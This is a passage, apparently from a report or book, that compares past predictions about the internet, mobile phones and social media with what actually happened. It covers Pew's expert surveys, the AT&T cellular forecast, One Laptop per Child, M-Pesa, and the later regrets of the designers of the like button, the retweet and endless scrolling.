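| Anyone anywhere will have mobile access at extremely low cost | Use | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Partly right | Mobile internet reached areas where 93 percent of people lived, but in some countries it was expensive |
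| Most well-equipped users will spend part of each day in virtual or augmented worlds | Use | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Wrong | Most people did not use either regularly |
| English will be so necessary online that it displaces some languages | Social | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Wrong | People mostly used the internet in their own languages |
| The internet will have made people much more tolerant | Social | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Wrong | The FBI recorded more hate crimes in 2020 than in 2008 |
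| Office workers in rich countries will willingly mix work and personal time, and benefit | Social | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Partly right | They mixed them, but often because of the pandemic |
| The internet will have enhanced human intelligence | Social | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Too vague to score | Nobody agreed on a measure |
| Institutions will be significantly more efficient and responsive | Social | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Too vague to score | The prediction set no standard for "significantly" |
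| Western technology firms will face penalties if they help authoritarian governments block protesters | Social | 2011 | 51% agreed | Wrong | Some firms cooperated with such governments without serious penalties elsewhere |

*The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports the 81 percent figure for 371 people who had regularly taken part in these surveys. Among all 895 respondents, the share was 76 percent. Builders were a minority in this survey too. Three percent called themselves pioneers or originators, 9 percent technology developers or administrators, and 14 percent business leaders or entrepreneurs. Even if all of these people were builders, they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

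Most respondents probably liked technology more than the public did. Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* describes them as a "largely pro-technology group", which may help explain why 72 percent expected institutions to improve and 26 percent did not. In the same survey, 61 percent chose a future in which information would flow online with few restrictions, but many of them added that they wanted this future and did not necessarily expect it.

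David Clark, the internet designer, gave one of the best answers from a builder in the 2005–06 survey. He expected English to remain the common language online while the use of local languages grew. He later explained that it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. In December 2020, 61 percent of websites were still in English, although only about a quarter of internet users spoke it, so the doubters were only partly right.

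The majority was also right to doubt that the internet would make people more tolerant. One doubter, the digital strategist Christine Boese, had expected extreme views to find support online and the middle ground to shrink. In 2020 she told Vogels and colleagues that events had still "greatly surprised" her, because she had thought the worst hostility would stay online, where people do not meet face to face. She also noted that acceptance of gay marriage had spread very quickly. Tolerance therefore grew in some respects, but without the predicted fall in violence, sectarian strife and bigotry.

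The review is more reliable as a source of second thoughts than as a measure of the experts' accuracy. The organisers chose these eight topics from the 33 in their four surveys after they could see how the predictions had turned out. They interviewed nine experts, several of whom had made forecasts that held up well. They also judged some predictions generously. They called the one about work and personal time "indisputably true" because people worked from home during the pandemic, although the original prediction was that people would blend the two willingly.

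### Carr and Cascio

The question about intelligence grew out of a dispute between two writers. In 2008 Nicholas Carr asked in The Atlantic, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" He had noticed that he now skimmed where he used to read deeply, and he blamed easy searching and constant distraction online. A year later the futurist Jamais Cascio replied in the same magazine that humanity's problems would force people to become smarter, and that technology was already helping them find meaning in confusing information and solve unfamiliar problems.

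Anderson and Rainie made the experts choose between two statements. The first was that people would be smarter and make better choices, and that "Nicholas Carr was wrong". The second was that the internet had not enhanced intelligence and might even be lowering the IQ of heavy users, and that Carr was right. Many respondents wrote that both were partly true. Carr stood by his view, but added that IQ was the wrong measure. He expected people to get better at finding and using information and worse at contemplation.

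Two Google employees were asked about their company's search engine, and both defended it without discussing how it made money. Peter Norvig, the research director, argued that it makes sense to concentrate on every page when a subject has only a few books, but that it is better to skim first and then concentrate when there are thousands of sources. Hal Varian, the chief economist, thought universal access would help talented people in poor countries most.

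By 2020 Cascio thought he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had regarded the internet as a technology of the mind, and equated the mind with intelligence. They had concentrated on tools for finding information, such as blogs and search engines, when the more important change was in how people dealt with each other. He now thought Facebook had done more damage than Google. He also regretted assuming that it was always good for marginalised groups to find each other online, since some were marginalised because they were harmful.

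At least one expert foresaw the emotional effects. Larry Press of California State University wrote in the 2009–10 survey that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. His remark was one sentence among hundreds of comments, and the survey had no question that would have shown how many people agreed with him.

Carr thought research had given his argument "broad new support". He cited experiments by the psychologist Adrian Ward in which people did worse on tests of memory and reasoning when their phones were nearby, even if they were not using them. Other researchers who repeated this work got mixed results. Vogels and colleagues cited a 2019 review in World Psychiatry that partly supported both men. It found signs of harm to attention, but also evidence that people use the internet to go beyond what they have memorised. Cascio's admission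 deserves more weight than Carr's claim of success, because it counted against Cascio himself. Carr, too, said the speed at which smartphones and social media had changed people's behaviour was "stunning".

### How often the majority was right

There are 23 predictions, 14 for 2014 and nine for 2020. To find the majority view, the count below groups people who challenged a prediction with those who disagreed with it, and leaves out those who did not answer. A majority that rejected a prediction counts as right if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

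| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and use (10 predictions) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Social effects (13 predictions) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Four predictions could not be scored because three were too vague and the one about civic involvement had no majority. Among the other 19, the majority was clearly right on 2 of 9 about technology and use (22 percent) and 4 of 10 about social effects (40 percent). Wise, by contrast, found that predictions of social effects were less accurate.

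But the difference depends on a few debatable decisions. Surveillance could equally count as a use of technology, which would make the scores 3 of 10 for technology and 3 of 9 for social effects. On health care, doubters outnumbered believers by only 41 percent to 39. If that prediction were also left out, the score on social effects would fall to 2 of 8, slightly below the score on technology. Other marks are also debatable, especially those for extremist groups, English and independent artists. There are too few predictions for the results to count for or against Wise's finding.

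In all four failed forecasts about technology and its use, the majority of experts expected too much too soon, as the videotex companies and Negroponte had done. On social effects, the majority was clearly right four times, when it warned about surveillance and rejected three sweeping claims about health care, tolerance and English. It also accepted four hopeful social predictions, about intelligence, institutions, working life and the conduct of technology firms, and none of them clearly came true.

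The experts were therefore not uniformly optimistic. In 2004 more of them expected surveillance to grow than expected civic life to improve, and nearly half expected extremist groups to grow. Some of their doubts were easy to get right, however, because a prediction with several parts is wrong if any one part is wrong.

The choice of questions also limited what the experts could get right. None of the 23 predictions mentioned advertising, although Google was already earning most of its money from it in 2004. None covered what would happen if companies designed their services to keep people online for longer. The closest prediction, which 56 percent accepted, was about addiction to virtual reality.

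## Mobile phones and the promise to connect the poor

The experts in Pew's surveys often expected new technology too soon, but forecasters of the mobile phone underestimated how quickly it would spread. In the best-known case, a study for AT&T around 1980 predicted that the United States would have only about 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own low-power transmitter, so that many callers can use the same radio channel at once.

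The United States had 109.5 million mobile subscribers in December 2000, or about 39 percent of the population, according to the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator. That was about 120 times the forecast.

### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

Accounts of the forecast give the same number but differ on who produced it. The earliest with a firm date, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993), cites "a consultant's study" without naming the consultant. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing a year or two later, credit AT&T's own Bell Labs. According to Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, AT&T filed the projection with the FCC, where Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, found it in 1981. In 1999 The Economist named McKinsey as the consultant and said the figure covered the whole world. The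 newsletter So What? repeats that version in *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), but wrongly describes the phones as smartphones, which did not exist in the early 1980s.

Some of these versions are compatible, since AT&T could have bought a study and then filed the results. But the figure can't have covered both the United States and the world. The American version is older and appears in more accounts, so it is probably correct. It is fairly certain that AT&T had such a projection, but much less certain that McKinsey wrote it. According to So What?, the consultants pointed to bulky handsets, poor battery life, patchy coverage and high costs. These accounts do not explain how the forecasters got from such problems to 900,000.

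The forecast was not the only reason AT&T gave up cellular service. People usually tell the story as a warning, in which AT&T believed the forecast, left the business and then had to pay $12.6 billion for McCaw's company. But according to Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, AT&T had been asking the FCC for radio channels since before 1968, and in 1979 it offered to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years. When a court settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, cellular counted as a local service and went to the new regional telephone companies. A higher forecast might have made AT&T fight harder to keep it.

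McCaw saw the same figure as good news. Licences then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, and he used AT&T's data to persuade bankers that the licences were worth far more. Sheth and Sisodia report that the typical subscriber paid $197 a month in 1985. At that rate, even 900,000 subscribers would pay more than $2.1 billion a year.

Forecasts were still too low long after the service had started. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that many early estimates put the number of subscribers in 1990 below one million. The industry passed one million within four years of its October 1983 launch. In 1993, analysts who were laughing at those estimates forecast 25 million subscribers by 1997. The actual number was 55 million, according to the FCC's *Eighth Annual CMRS Competition Report* (2003). These forecasts were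 all too low, which suggests a shared error.

The forecasters seem to have assumed that future mobile phones would be like those of their time. AT&T's trial in Chicago, which began in 1979, served 2,000 customers and was meant to show how many businesses of different kinds would subscribe. A handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, but some cost less than $100 ten years later. Personal users accounted for 25 percent of phones sold in 1988 and about 47 percent of customers in 1994. As with the wired telephone, companies first saw the mobile phone as a business tool, and then ordinary people wanted it for themselves. There had been signs of this demand before cellular service, when New Yorkers could wait years for a mobile telephone because there were so few channels.

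### Cooper and the handheld phone

Martin Cooper of Motorola made the first public call from a handheld cellular phone in New York in April 1973, to Joel Engel, his rival at Bell Labs. AT&T was concentrating on car phones, but Cooper thought a telephone number should belong to a person instead of a place or a vehicle. He has often repeated a joke from those days that everyone would one day get a number at birth, and anyone who didn't answer would be dead.

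He was right that people would carry their phones, though he may have embellished the story since. In 1999 he told RCR Wireless he had predicted that more than half of cellular phones would be portable within five years of the commercial launch, and that "it happened a lot sooner than that". But Leinster (1984), in the Fortune article *Mobile phones*, defined the new industry as "phones in cars". In the same RCR Wireless article, a Canadian manager recalls that in 1985 phones not attached to a car were the exception, cost $2,500 and sold poorly.

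People imagined pocket telephones long before they existed. FEE's *We Could Have Had Cell Phones 40 Years Earlier* (2017) describes a 1945 magazine article in which the head of the FCC said that millions of citizens would soon use "handie-talkies". The FCC did not set aside channels for cellular service until decades later. Snopes' *Is This Cellphone Prediction from 1953 Real?* (2019) examines a newspaper clipping headlined "There'll Be No Escape in Future From Telephones", in which Mark Sullivan, the president of Pacific Telephone and Telegraph, predicted that people would carry telephones with them.

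Cooper has become more critical of how people use his invention. When a BBC presenter told him in 2022 that she spent more than five hours a day on her phone, he advised her to "get a life". In 2023 he told the Associated Press that he worried most about the loss of privacy, because phones record so much about their owners. He also worried about harmful material reaching children and people looking at their phones while crossing the road. He still expects phones to improve education and health care.

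These criticisms came decades after the first call, so they do not show that Cooper foresaw the harms. He has said he could not have imagined a phone that was also a camera and an internet terminal. Others had foreseen interruptions, which did not depend on those features, but their concern was dismissed. Paul Baran wrote in 1969 about portable telephones ringing at the wrong time, and the 1953 headline contained the same complaint.

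### Weiser's calm technology

Mark Weiser, the chief technologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought more carefully about interruption than the people selling phones did. In a 1991 Scientific American article, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, he predicted that computers would become so common and well designed that people would stop noticing them. A room might contain more than a hundred "tabs" the size of a sticky note, ten or twenty "pads" the size of a sheet of paper, and one or two "boards" the size of a blackboard. His laboratory had built working versions of all three.

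Weiser also saw that many small computers could become a nuisance. In *Designing Calm Technology* (1995) and *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), he and his colleague John Seely Brown argued that people can be aware of far more than they can concentrate on. A driver hears the engine without listening to it, but notices at once if it makes an odd sound. Similarly, a calm device stays at the edge of its owner's attention until it is needed, and returns there afterward.

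Their favourite example was a plastic string about eight feet long, which the artist Natalie Jeremijenko had hung from a small motor in the laboratory's ceiling. Each piece of data passing through a nearby network cable made the motor twitch. When the network was busy, the string whirled and made a faint noise, so people in the corridor could tell without looking at a screen. Weiser and Brown contrasted this with pagers, cellphones, email and the web, which they said bombarded people.

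Weiser was right about the problem, but his solution has had little influence on the phone. He imagined pads that, like scrap paper, anyone could pick up and nobody would own. People instead bought one expensive personal device and kept it with them all day. In 1991 he expected computing to become as refreshing as a walk in the woods, but few smartphone owners would describe it that way.

Weiser also warned that hundreds of networked computers able to sense people nearby could allow worse surveillance than any earlier totalitarian state's. He thought engineers could prevent this with good encryption and careful design. But he did not discuss how companies would make money from such devices. Calm design, like Herbert Simon's advice to save people's attention, conflicts with selling advertising.

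### What the iPhone was for

Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007 as three products in one: an iPod with a wide screen, a mobile phone and an internet device. He said "the killer app is making calls" and spent much of the presentation on contacts, voicemail, music and maps. The device was close to the pocket computer that Bill Gates had described in 1995.

Jobs hoped to sell about 10 million phones in 2008, one percent of the world market, and Apple sold nearly 14 million. His forecast of how people would use the phones was much less accurate. Calls now take up a small part of the time people spend on their phones, and most of the rest goes to apps that other companies wrote. Jobs at first refused to allow such apps, partly because he worried that a badly written one could disrupt the telephone network, but Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. Many of the most popular apps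 were free and sold advertising, so their owners had more reason to compete for people's time than Apple, which sold phones.

The writer Cal Newport argued in The New York Times in 2019 that Jobs never intended people to use the iPhone as a constant companion. Andy Grignon, an engineer on the project, had told him it was supposed to be an iPod that made calls. This fits the presentation, but it is too easy an excuse for Apple, which had eleven years between the App Store and Newport's article to see how people were using the phone.

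Some of the people who designed the iPhone have since expressed regret. In 2017 Tony Fadell, who led the hardware team, said he sometimes woke in a cold sweat wondering what they had brought into the world. Jony Ive, Apple's chief designer, said the same year that "constant use" was a misuse of the phone. In 2025 Ive said that some products he had worked on had unpleasant effects nobody intended, and that designers were still responsible for those effects.

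Imran Chaudhri, who worked on the iPhone's interface, said in 2018 that he had realised early that notifications would be distracting. He said he had argued for giving users more control over them, but marketing staff objected because it would make the devices seem less cool. Apple added a "do not disturb" setting in 2012 and a tool for limiting screen time in 2018. If he remembers correctly, someone at Apple foresaw the distraction, but the company put business needs first. This is one person's recollection, and Apple has not published records that would confirm it.

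### One Laptop per Child

Builders made much larger promises about poor countries than about rich ones. Negroponte, who had expected the internet to bring world peace, announced a "$100 laptop" in 2005 through the charity One Laptop per Child. He spoke of distributing 100 million to 150 million laptops within about three years. He insisted it was an education project, not a laptop project. He expected children to use the machines to explore, teach themselves and teach one another, even where schools were poor.

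The laptop cost nearly $190 when mass production began in 2007, and governments took only about three million. Still, it used little power, its screen was readable in sunlight, and its low price encouraged manufacturers to make small, cheap laptops for everyone.

Peru bought more than 800,000 of the laptops, which allowed researchers to test the educational claim. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia et al., 2012) compared about 320 small rural primary schools, most of which had received laptops by lottery. After 15 months, the schools with laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. Pupils with laptops used computers much more at school and at home, but did no better in mathematics or language. They did slightly better on tests of general reasoning, verbal fluency and speed.

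Fifteen months may be too short to change how children learn, so *Laptops in the Long-Run*, by Cueto and colleagues, followed a larger group of 531 schools for about ten years. It found no significant effect on test results, completion of primary or secondary school, or university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. The pupils became better at using computers, but the early gains in reasoning did not show up in the longer study.

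Supporters of the programme can fairly say that Peru did not test their whole idea, because few of the schools had internet access and the teachers received little training. But Negroponte had argued that children could learn with very little help from teachers, so weak teaching is a poor excuse for the result. The laptops arrived and the children used them, as predicted, but the children did not learn more of what schools teach.

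### Internet.org

In August 2013 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, launched Internet.org with six technology companies, including Samsung, Nokia and Qualcomm. The partners promised to bring affordable internet access to the five billion people who lacked it. In an accompanying paper, *Is Connectivity a Human Right?*, Zuckerberg wrote that only 2.7 billion people were online and that the number was growing by less than 9 percent a year. He expected networks to become ten times as efficient and apps to use a tenth as much data, so that delivering a service would cost a hundredth as much within five to ten years.

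Zuckerberg said Facebook might not make a profit from these users for a very long time, if ever. The following year, Deloitte estimated in a report for Facebook that raising internet access in developing countries to the level of rich ones could lift 160 million people out of extreme poverty. Deloitte based this on the correlation between income and internet use elsewhere, but it is hard to tell from such a correlation how much internet use raises incomes and how much higher incomes let people afford the internet.

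The main product was Free Basics, an app that gave people free access to Facebook and a small set of other sites. India's telecommunications regulator banned such schemes in February 2016 because they let a company choose which parts of the internet would be free. In 2017 the citizen media group Global Voices tested the app in six countries and found that it offered little in many local languages and gave Facebook data about people's use of other sites. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that software faults had led mobile operators to charge users for data that was supposed to be free, about $7.8 million a month by mid-2021. Facebook said it was working to fix the problem. In Myanmar, where Facebook was effectively the internet for many people, easy access also helped hatred spread.

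Facebook said in 2018 that its efforts had brought nearly 100 million people online. Roughly a billion people had joined the internet since 2013, so Facebook would account for about a tenth of the increase even if none of its 100 million would have come online otherwise. About six billion people are online now, so Zuckerberg's prediction about access was partly right. But most of them came online because phones became cheaper and ordinary mobile operators extended their networks, so the growth is little evidence that his programme worked.

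### Mobile money in Kenya

The best evidence that mobile phones reduced poverty comes from M-Pesa, a service originally meant only to help people repay small loans by phone. Vodafone and its Kenyan affiliate Safaricom began testing it in 2005, with money from the British government. Nick Hughes and Susie Lonie, who ran the project, wrote in 2007 that customers in the trial soon found other uses, such as sending money to relatives or depositing cash before a journey so they wouldn't have to carry it. Safaricom dropped the focus on loans and launched the service in March 2007 with the slogan "Send money home".

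A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone account. The customer sends some of it by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. Neither person needs a bank account or an internet connection.

Tavneet Suri and William Jack measured M-Pesa's effects in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016). They surveyed Kenyan households several times between 2008 and 2014 and compared places where the number of M-Pesa agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty and had helped about 185,000 women move from farming into business or retail as their main occupation.

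Their earlier work suggests a reason. When a household suffered a setback such as an illness or a lost harvest, people without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7 percent, while users hardly cut theirs. Friends and relatives could send help from much farther away.

Nobody assigned agents to villages at random, so agents may have clustered in faster-growing places that would have become richer anyway. Suri and Jack looked for earlier differences that would explain the result and found none. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere argued in 2019 that Suri and Jack paid too little attention to small businesses that failed, new debts and profits that left the country. These objections make the 2 percent figure less certain, but the evidence for it is still much stronger than any evidence for the larger promises.

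M-Pesa's builders expected it to widen access to financial services, but few people forecast that sending money by text message would measurably reduce poverty. M-Pesa had an advantage over One Laptop per Child, which Negroponte was selling to education ministers who would not be using the laptops. M-Pesa's customers were already paying bus drivers and couriers to carry cash home, and its managers changed the product when they saw what people wanted.

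| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will have about 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000 (AT&T) | Other | Wrong | It had 109.5 million |
| People will carry their telephones with them (Sullivan, Cooper) | Use | Right | Billions of people do |
| Rooms will be full of computers that people hardly notice (Weiser) | Use | Partly right | Many household objects contain computers, but people notice their phones constantly |
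| Calls will be the iPhone's most important use (Jobs) | Use | Wrong | People spend far more time in apps |
| One Laptop per Child will distribute at least 100 million laptops within a few years (Negroponte) | Other | Wrong | It distributed about three million |
| Children with laptops will learn much more, even in poor schools (Negroponte) | Use plus social change | Wrong | Peruvian pupils did not do better at school |
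| The other five billion people will get affordable internet access (Zuckerberg) | Use | Partly right | More than three billion have come online |
| Kenyans will use their phones to repay small loans (Vodafone) | Use | Partly right | Some did, but sending money became the main use |

### Trust in government

Promoters had also expected connected citizens to hold their governments to account. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya tested this in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of the spread of 3G, the first kind of mobile network fast enough for comfortable web browsing and video. They then checked whether opinions changed more in regions that gained coverage than in other regions of the same country.

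Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage reduced the share of people with confidence in their national government by about six percentage points. The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the state censored newspapers and television. This suggests that people were learning things their governments had kept from them. After the Panama Papers exposed politicians' offshore accounts in 2016, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt.

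3G coverage might have spread fastest in places that were already becoming discontented. To check, the three economists compared regions by how often they had lightning. Lightning damages equipment and makes networks more expensive to build, so regions with frequent lightning got 3G more slowly for reasons unrelated to politics. The comparison supported the same conclusion.

Whether this result is good depends on the government. It is reasonable for people to lose confidence in a corrupt government, and the optimists of the 1990s wanted them to. But in Europe, the votes that governing parties lost went to populist parties, and other opposition parties gained nothing. The promoters were partly right that the technology would expose corruption, but they had said little about who would benefit.

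### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo and colleagues tested the phone's effect on individuals in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). The team included Adrian Ward, whose experiments on nearby phones Carr had cited. They recruited 467 people and asked them to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, so participants had something like the phone Cooper had in mind, and they could still use the internet on other computers. A randomly chosen half started at once, and the rest served as a comparison group before doing the same.

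Average daily screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161. Participants' ability to concentrate was tested with a task in which people watch a stream of changing pictures and must respond to only some of them. It improved by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which the researchers compare with reversing about ten years of normal decline with age. Mental health and general satisfaction improved by about half a standard deviation. Of all participants, 91 percent improved on at least one of the three measures, though many people would do so without any treatment, because they could improve on any of the three. During the block, people reported spending more time exercising, outdoors and with others in person.

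Half a standard deviation is a large effect for such a simple change. The researchers note that symptoms of depression improved more than they do on average with antidepressants in clinical trials. That comparison favors the block, because drug trials give the control group a placebo, while everyone in this trial knew whether their internet was off. People who volunteer to give up mobile internet may expect to feel better without it. Expectations have less influence on the attention task, and the effect there was smaller.

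The trial could not show which part of the mobile internet caused the harm, because the app blocked maps and banking along with social media and video. It did show that mobile internet is hard to give up, since only about a quarter of the participants, all of them volunteers, kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

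## What social media founders predicted and what was measured

Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004, and Twitter, a service for publishing very short messages, opened to the public in 2006. Zuckerberg made his fullest predictions for Facebook in February 2012, when the company applied to sell shares to the public. In his letter to investors, *Facebook IPO* (2012), he compared the internet and mobile phones to the printing press and television. He said those earlier inventions had given more people a voice and brought everyone closer together.

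He argued that people who shared more about themselves, even just with close friends, would understand others better, form more and stronger relationships, and come across more diverse perspectives. In politics, he expected that so many people would speak up that nobody could ignore them, and that governments would become "more responsive" to concerns people raised directly. He also believed that leaders would emerge "across all countries" to defend the right to share information.

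In the letter, Zuckerberg does not mention any way that sharing might hurt people. He does explain that Facebook settled arguments about its product by building something and seeing what worked. The company could try thousands of versions of the site at once. These tests could show within days whether a change made people click more, but not whether it improved friendships or made officials more accountable. So although Zuckerberg had excellent data on how people used Facebook, he had almost none on his larger predictions.

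In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had to explain to two US Senate committees what had gone wrong at Facebook. About 300,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected information about tens of millions of their friends. The quiz's developer had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A Russian agency had also run about 470 Facebook accounts and pages, whose posts may have reached 126 million people. In his written *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he admitted, "We didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility."

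In this admission, Zuckerberg regretted only that other people had misused Facebook's tools. He did not discuss whether the company's own methods of keeping people's attention had done harm. He also stood by his original prediction, pointing out that users had raised more than $20 million after Hurricane Harvey and that Facebook had helped more than two million people register to vote. He was sure that people would one day look back on Facebook's work as "a positive force in the world".

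### Twitter and the Egyptian revolution

Twitter published its best-known statement of its beliefs, *The Tweets Must Flow*, on its blog on 28 January 2011, during mass protests in Egypt. Columbia Journalism Review attributes the post to Biz Stone, a co-founder, and Alex Macgillivray, the company's chief lawyer. They wrote that the open exchange of information "can have a positive global impact" and that some tweets might help to change a repressed country.

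In the same post, Twitter made a firmer promise, that it would make only narrow exceptions to its policy of leaving tweets up. A year later, Twitter (2012) announced that it would start withholding tweets in particular countries, and gave the French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples. This was a retreat, but people elsewhere could still read tweets that Twitter would otherwise have had to remove for everyone.

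Evan Williams, another co-founder, recalled a much bolder belief in an interview with The New York Times, reported by Calfas (2017). He had thought that once everybody could speak freely, "the world is automatically going to be a better place", but added, "I was wrong about that." According to the Portland Mercury (2017), he was responding to a list of problems that included murders shown live on Facebook, abuse on Twitter and fake news. The newspaper also quoted his explanation that systems funded by advertising "can only reward attention".

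By 2023 Williams was questioning the whole idea of social media, according to Fortune (2023). Elon Musk had bought Twitter seven months earlier, and many users and advertisers had left. Williams was unhappy with how Musk was running Twitter, so his doubts were partly about Musk's management.

Wael Ghonim, who worked in marketing at Google, made the boldest prediction. His anonymous Facebook page about a young Egyptian killed by police had become a rallying point for the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. On 11 February 2011, minutes after Mubarak gave up power, Ghonim said, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet." In The Nation's *Revolution 2.0*, he explains that the regime had dominated the media since the 1970s but could not dominate the internet.

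In 2013 the army overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, and Ghonim had to leave Egypt. In MIT Technology Review's *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution*, he told the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that he had been wrong. Mubarak had largely ignored the internet, but the new government filled it with propaganda and terrorised people who spoke out online. Like Barlow in 1996, Ghonim had not expected governments to learn how to control the internet. He also found that his fellow revolutionaries argued bitterly online, and thought that likes and retweets encouraged people to broadcast their opinions instead of discussing them.

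He still thought the internet was a great tool for organising. He had been uninterested in politics until he found a Facebook group of about 100,000 people who supported an opposition figure. In a TED talk, *Let's design social media that drives real change*, he said that the Arab Spring had shown both social media's greatest potential and its greatest shortcomings.

### The like button

The people who designed individual features made more modest predictions than the founders. In 2007 Leah Pearlman, a manager at Facebook, noticed that posts were attracting many comments that all meant "I like this". She wanted a button to replace them, so that the remaining comments would be better. The Ringer (2017) reports that Justin Rosenstein, an engineer who worked on the button with her, also hoped it would make people kinder.

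In *No Dislike Button on Facebook* (2013), before he had publicly expressed any regrets, Rosenstein said that he had wanted to reduce the effort of being positive to a single click. Users asked for a dislike button more than any other feature, but he thought they had missed the point, which was to favour a world where people "affirm each other".

Several companies were working on the idea of a like button. An employee of the review site Yelp sketched thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in 2005, and a small social network called FriendFeed launched a like button in October 2007. *The Like button almost didn't make it onto Facebook* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg resisted the button for nearly two years because he feared it would clutter the site and make it seem trivial. Facebook introduced it in February 2009.

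The button let people show approval without writing anything, as Pearlman and Rosenstein had wanted. But Facebook also used likes to decide which posts to show to more people and to learn which advertisements might interest each person. Rosenstein told The Ringer that using likes to choose posts encouraged clickbait, which people might like without thinking it worth their time.

Pearlman, who had left to draw comics, found that checking her own likes made her feel bad. She hired someone to run her Facebook page and installed software that hid the feed. She had also begun to base her self-worth on likes, according to a 2018 BBC report reposted by Citi Newsroom.

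The like button's designers predicted its immediate benefits. Their mistake was to think only about the person clicking and the person receiving the like, and to overlook what Facebook could do with trillions of likes. Martin Reeves, who co-wrote a 2025 book about the button, argues instead that nobody could have forecast its side effects, since they could not even predict its benefits.

### The retweet

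Before 2009, Twitter users who wanted to pass on a message had to copy it into a new one and add "RT" and the original writer's name. Chris Wetherell led the team that replaced this with the retweet button. He told BuzzFeed News that he had expected it to help people from under-represented groups be heard. The team talked about earthquakes and other emergencies when news needs to travel fast. He recalled only two or three occasions when anyone asked what people would share.

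Wetherell changed his mind in 2014, when he watched people use the retweet button to coordinate Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. They could spread a false impression of a target faster than she could respond. He compared what his team had done to handing a four-year-old a loaded weapon. An analysis of 316,669 Gamergate tweets found that 69 percent were retweets, which shows how heavily the campaign relied on the button, but the article gives no comparable figure for ordinary arguments on Twitter.

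Wetherell still opposes abolishing the retweet, because people with money could then pay those with large audiences to spread their messages. He would prefer to suspend the button for groups of users who repeatedly spread abuse. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, suggested that people might think more carefully if they had to add a comment when retweeting. Twitter tested this before the 2020 US election by prompting users to write something when they pressed retweet. Sharing fell by about 20 percent, but nearly half of the additional comments were a single word, and the company dropped the idea that December.

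### Endless scrolling

Aza Raskin is usually described as the inventor of endless scrolling, which he designed in 2006 at a small software company called Humanized. When readers neared the bottom of a page, more material appeared automatically, so they never had to click "next". Microsoft's search site, Live.com, already had something similar.

*No more "more" pages?* (Matt, 2006), a post on a software design blog, records the company's original argument against page breaks. Raskin's colleague Atul Varma wrote that page breaks interrupted people's reading and gave them "the opportunity to leave the site", which they often took. Microsoft had found that people looked at more search results without page breaks. Two readers raised the main objection in comments that day. One suggested that the pause at the end of a page was useful because it made people think about what they were looking for.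 The other doubted that looking at more results should be the aim.

In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin says he wanted to remove pointless choices and was "blind" to how companies with an incentive to capture attention would use his design. The 2006 post partly supports this account. Humanized knew that people would stay longer, but saw this as a benefit to readers and did not consider how a company that sold advertising would use it.

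Raskin's estimate that scrolling wastes about half a million human lifetimes a month is harder to believe. At 80 years per lifetime, that is about 350 billion hours, or 70 hours a month for each of five billion social media users. This is more than two hours a day, roughly all the time people spend on social media, so the estimate is right only if scrolling wastes almost every minute, including time spent messaging friends.

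### Parker's confession

The inventors of these features say they meant well. But according to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at an event in Philadelphia in 2017 that the people who built such services had asked how to take up as much of users' time and attention as possible. Likes and comments gave users a small reward, which encouraged them to post more and so receive more likes and comments. Parker called this "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" and said that he, Zuckerberg and Kevin Systrom of Instagram "understood this consciously" and "did it anyway".

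If this is accurate, the founders foresaw the harm but put business needs first. But Parker stopped being Facebook's president in 2005, four years before it had a like button, and Zuckerberg resisted the button for almost two of those years. Reeves and his co-author found no conscious villains in the button's history, according to *Liking the like?*, the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' review of their book. Parker also said he might not have understood the consequences of a network with a billion or two billion users. The founders may have known they were competing for people's time without foreseeing the effects.

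A former Facebook employee told the BBC in 2018 that people inside the company knew the product was addictive. Facebook replied that wanting something to be addictive was never part of its design process.

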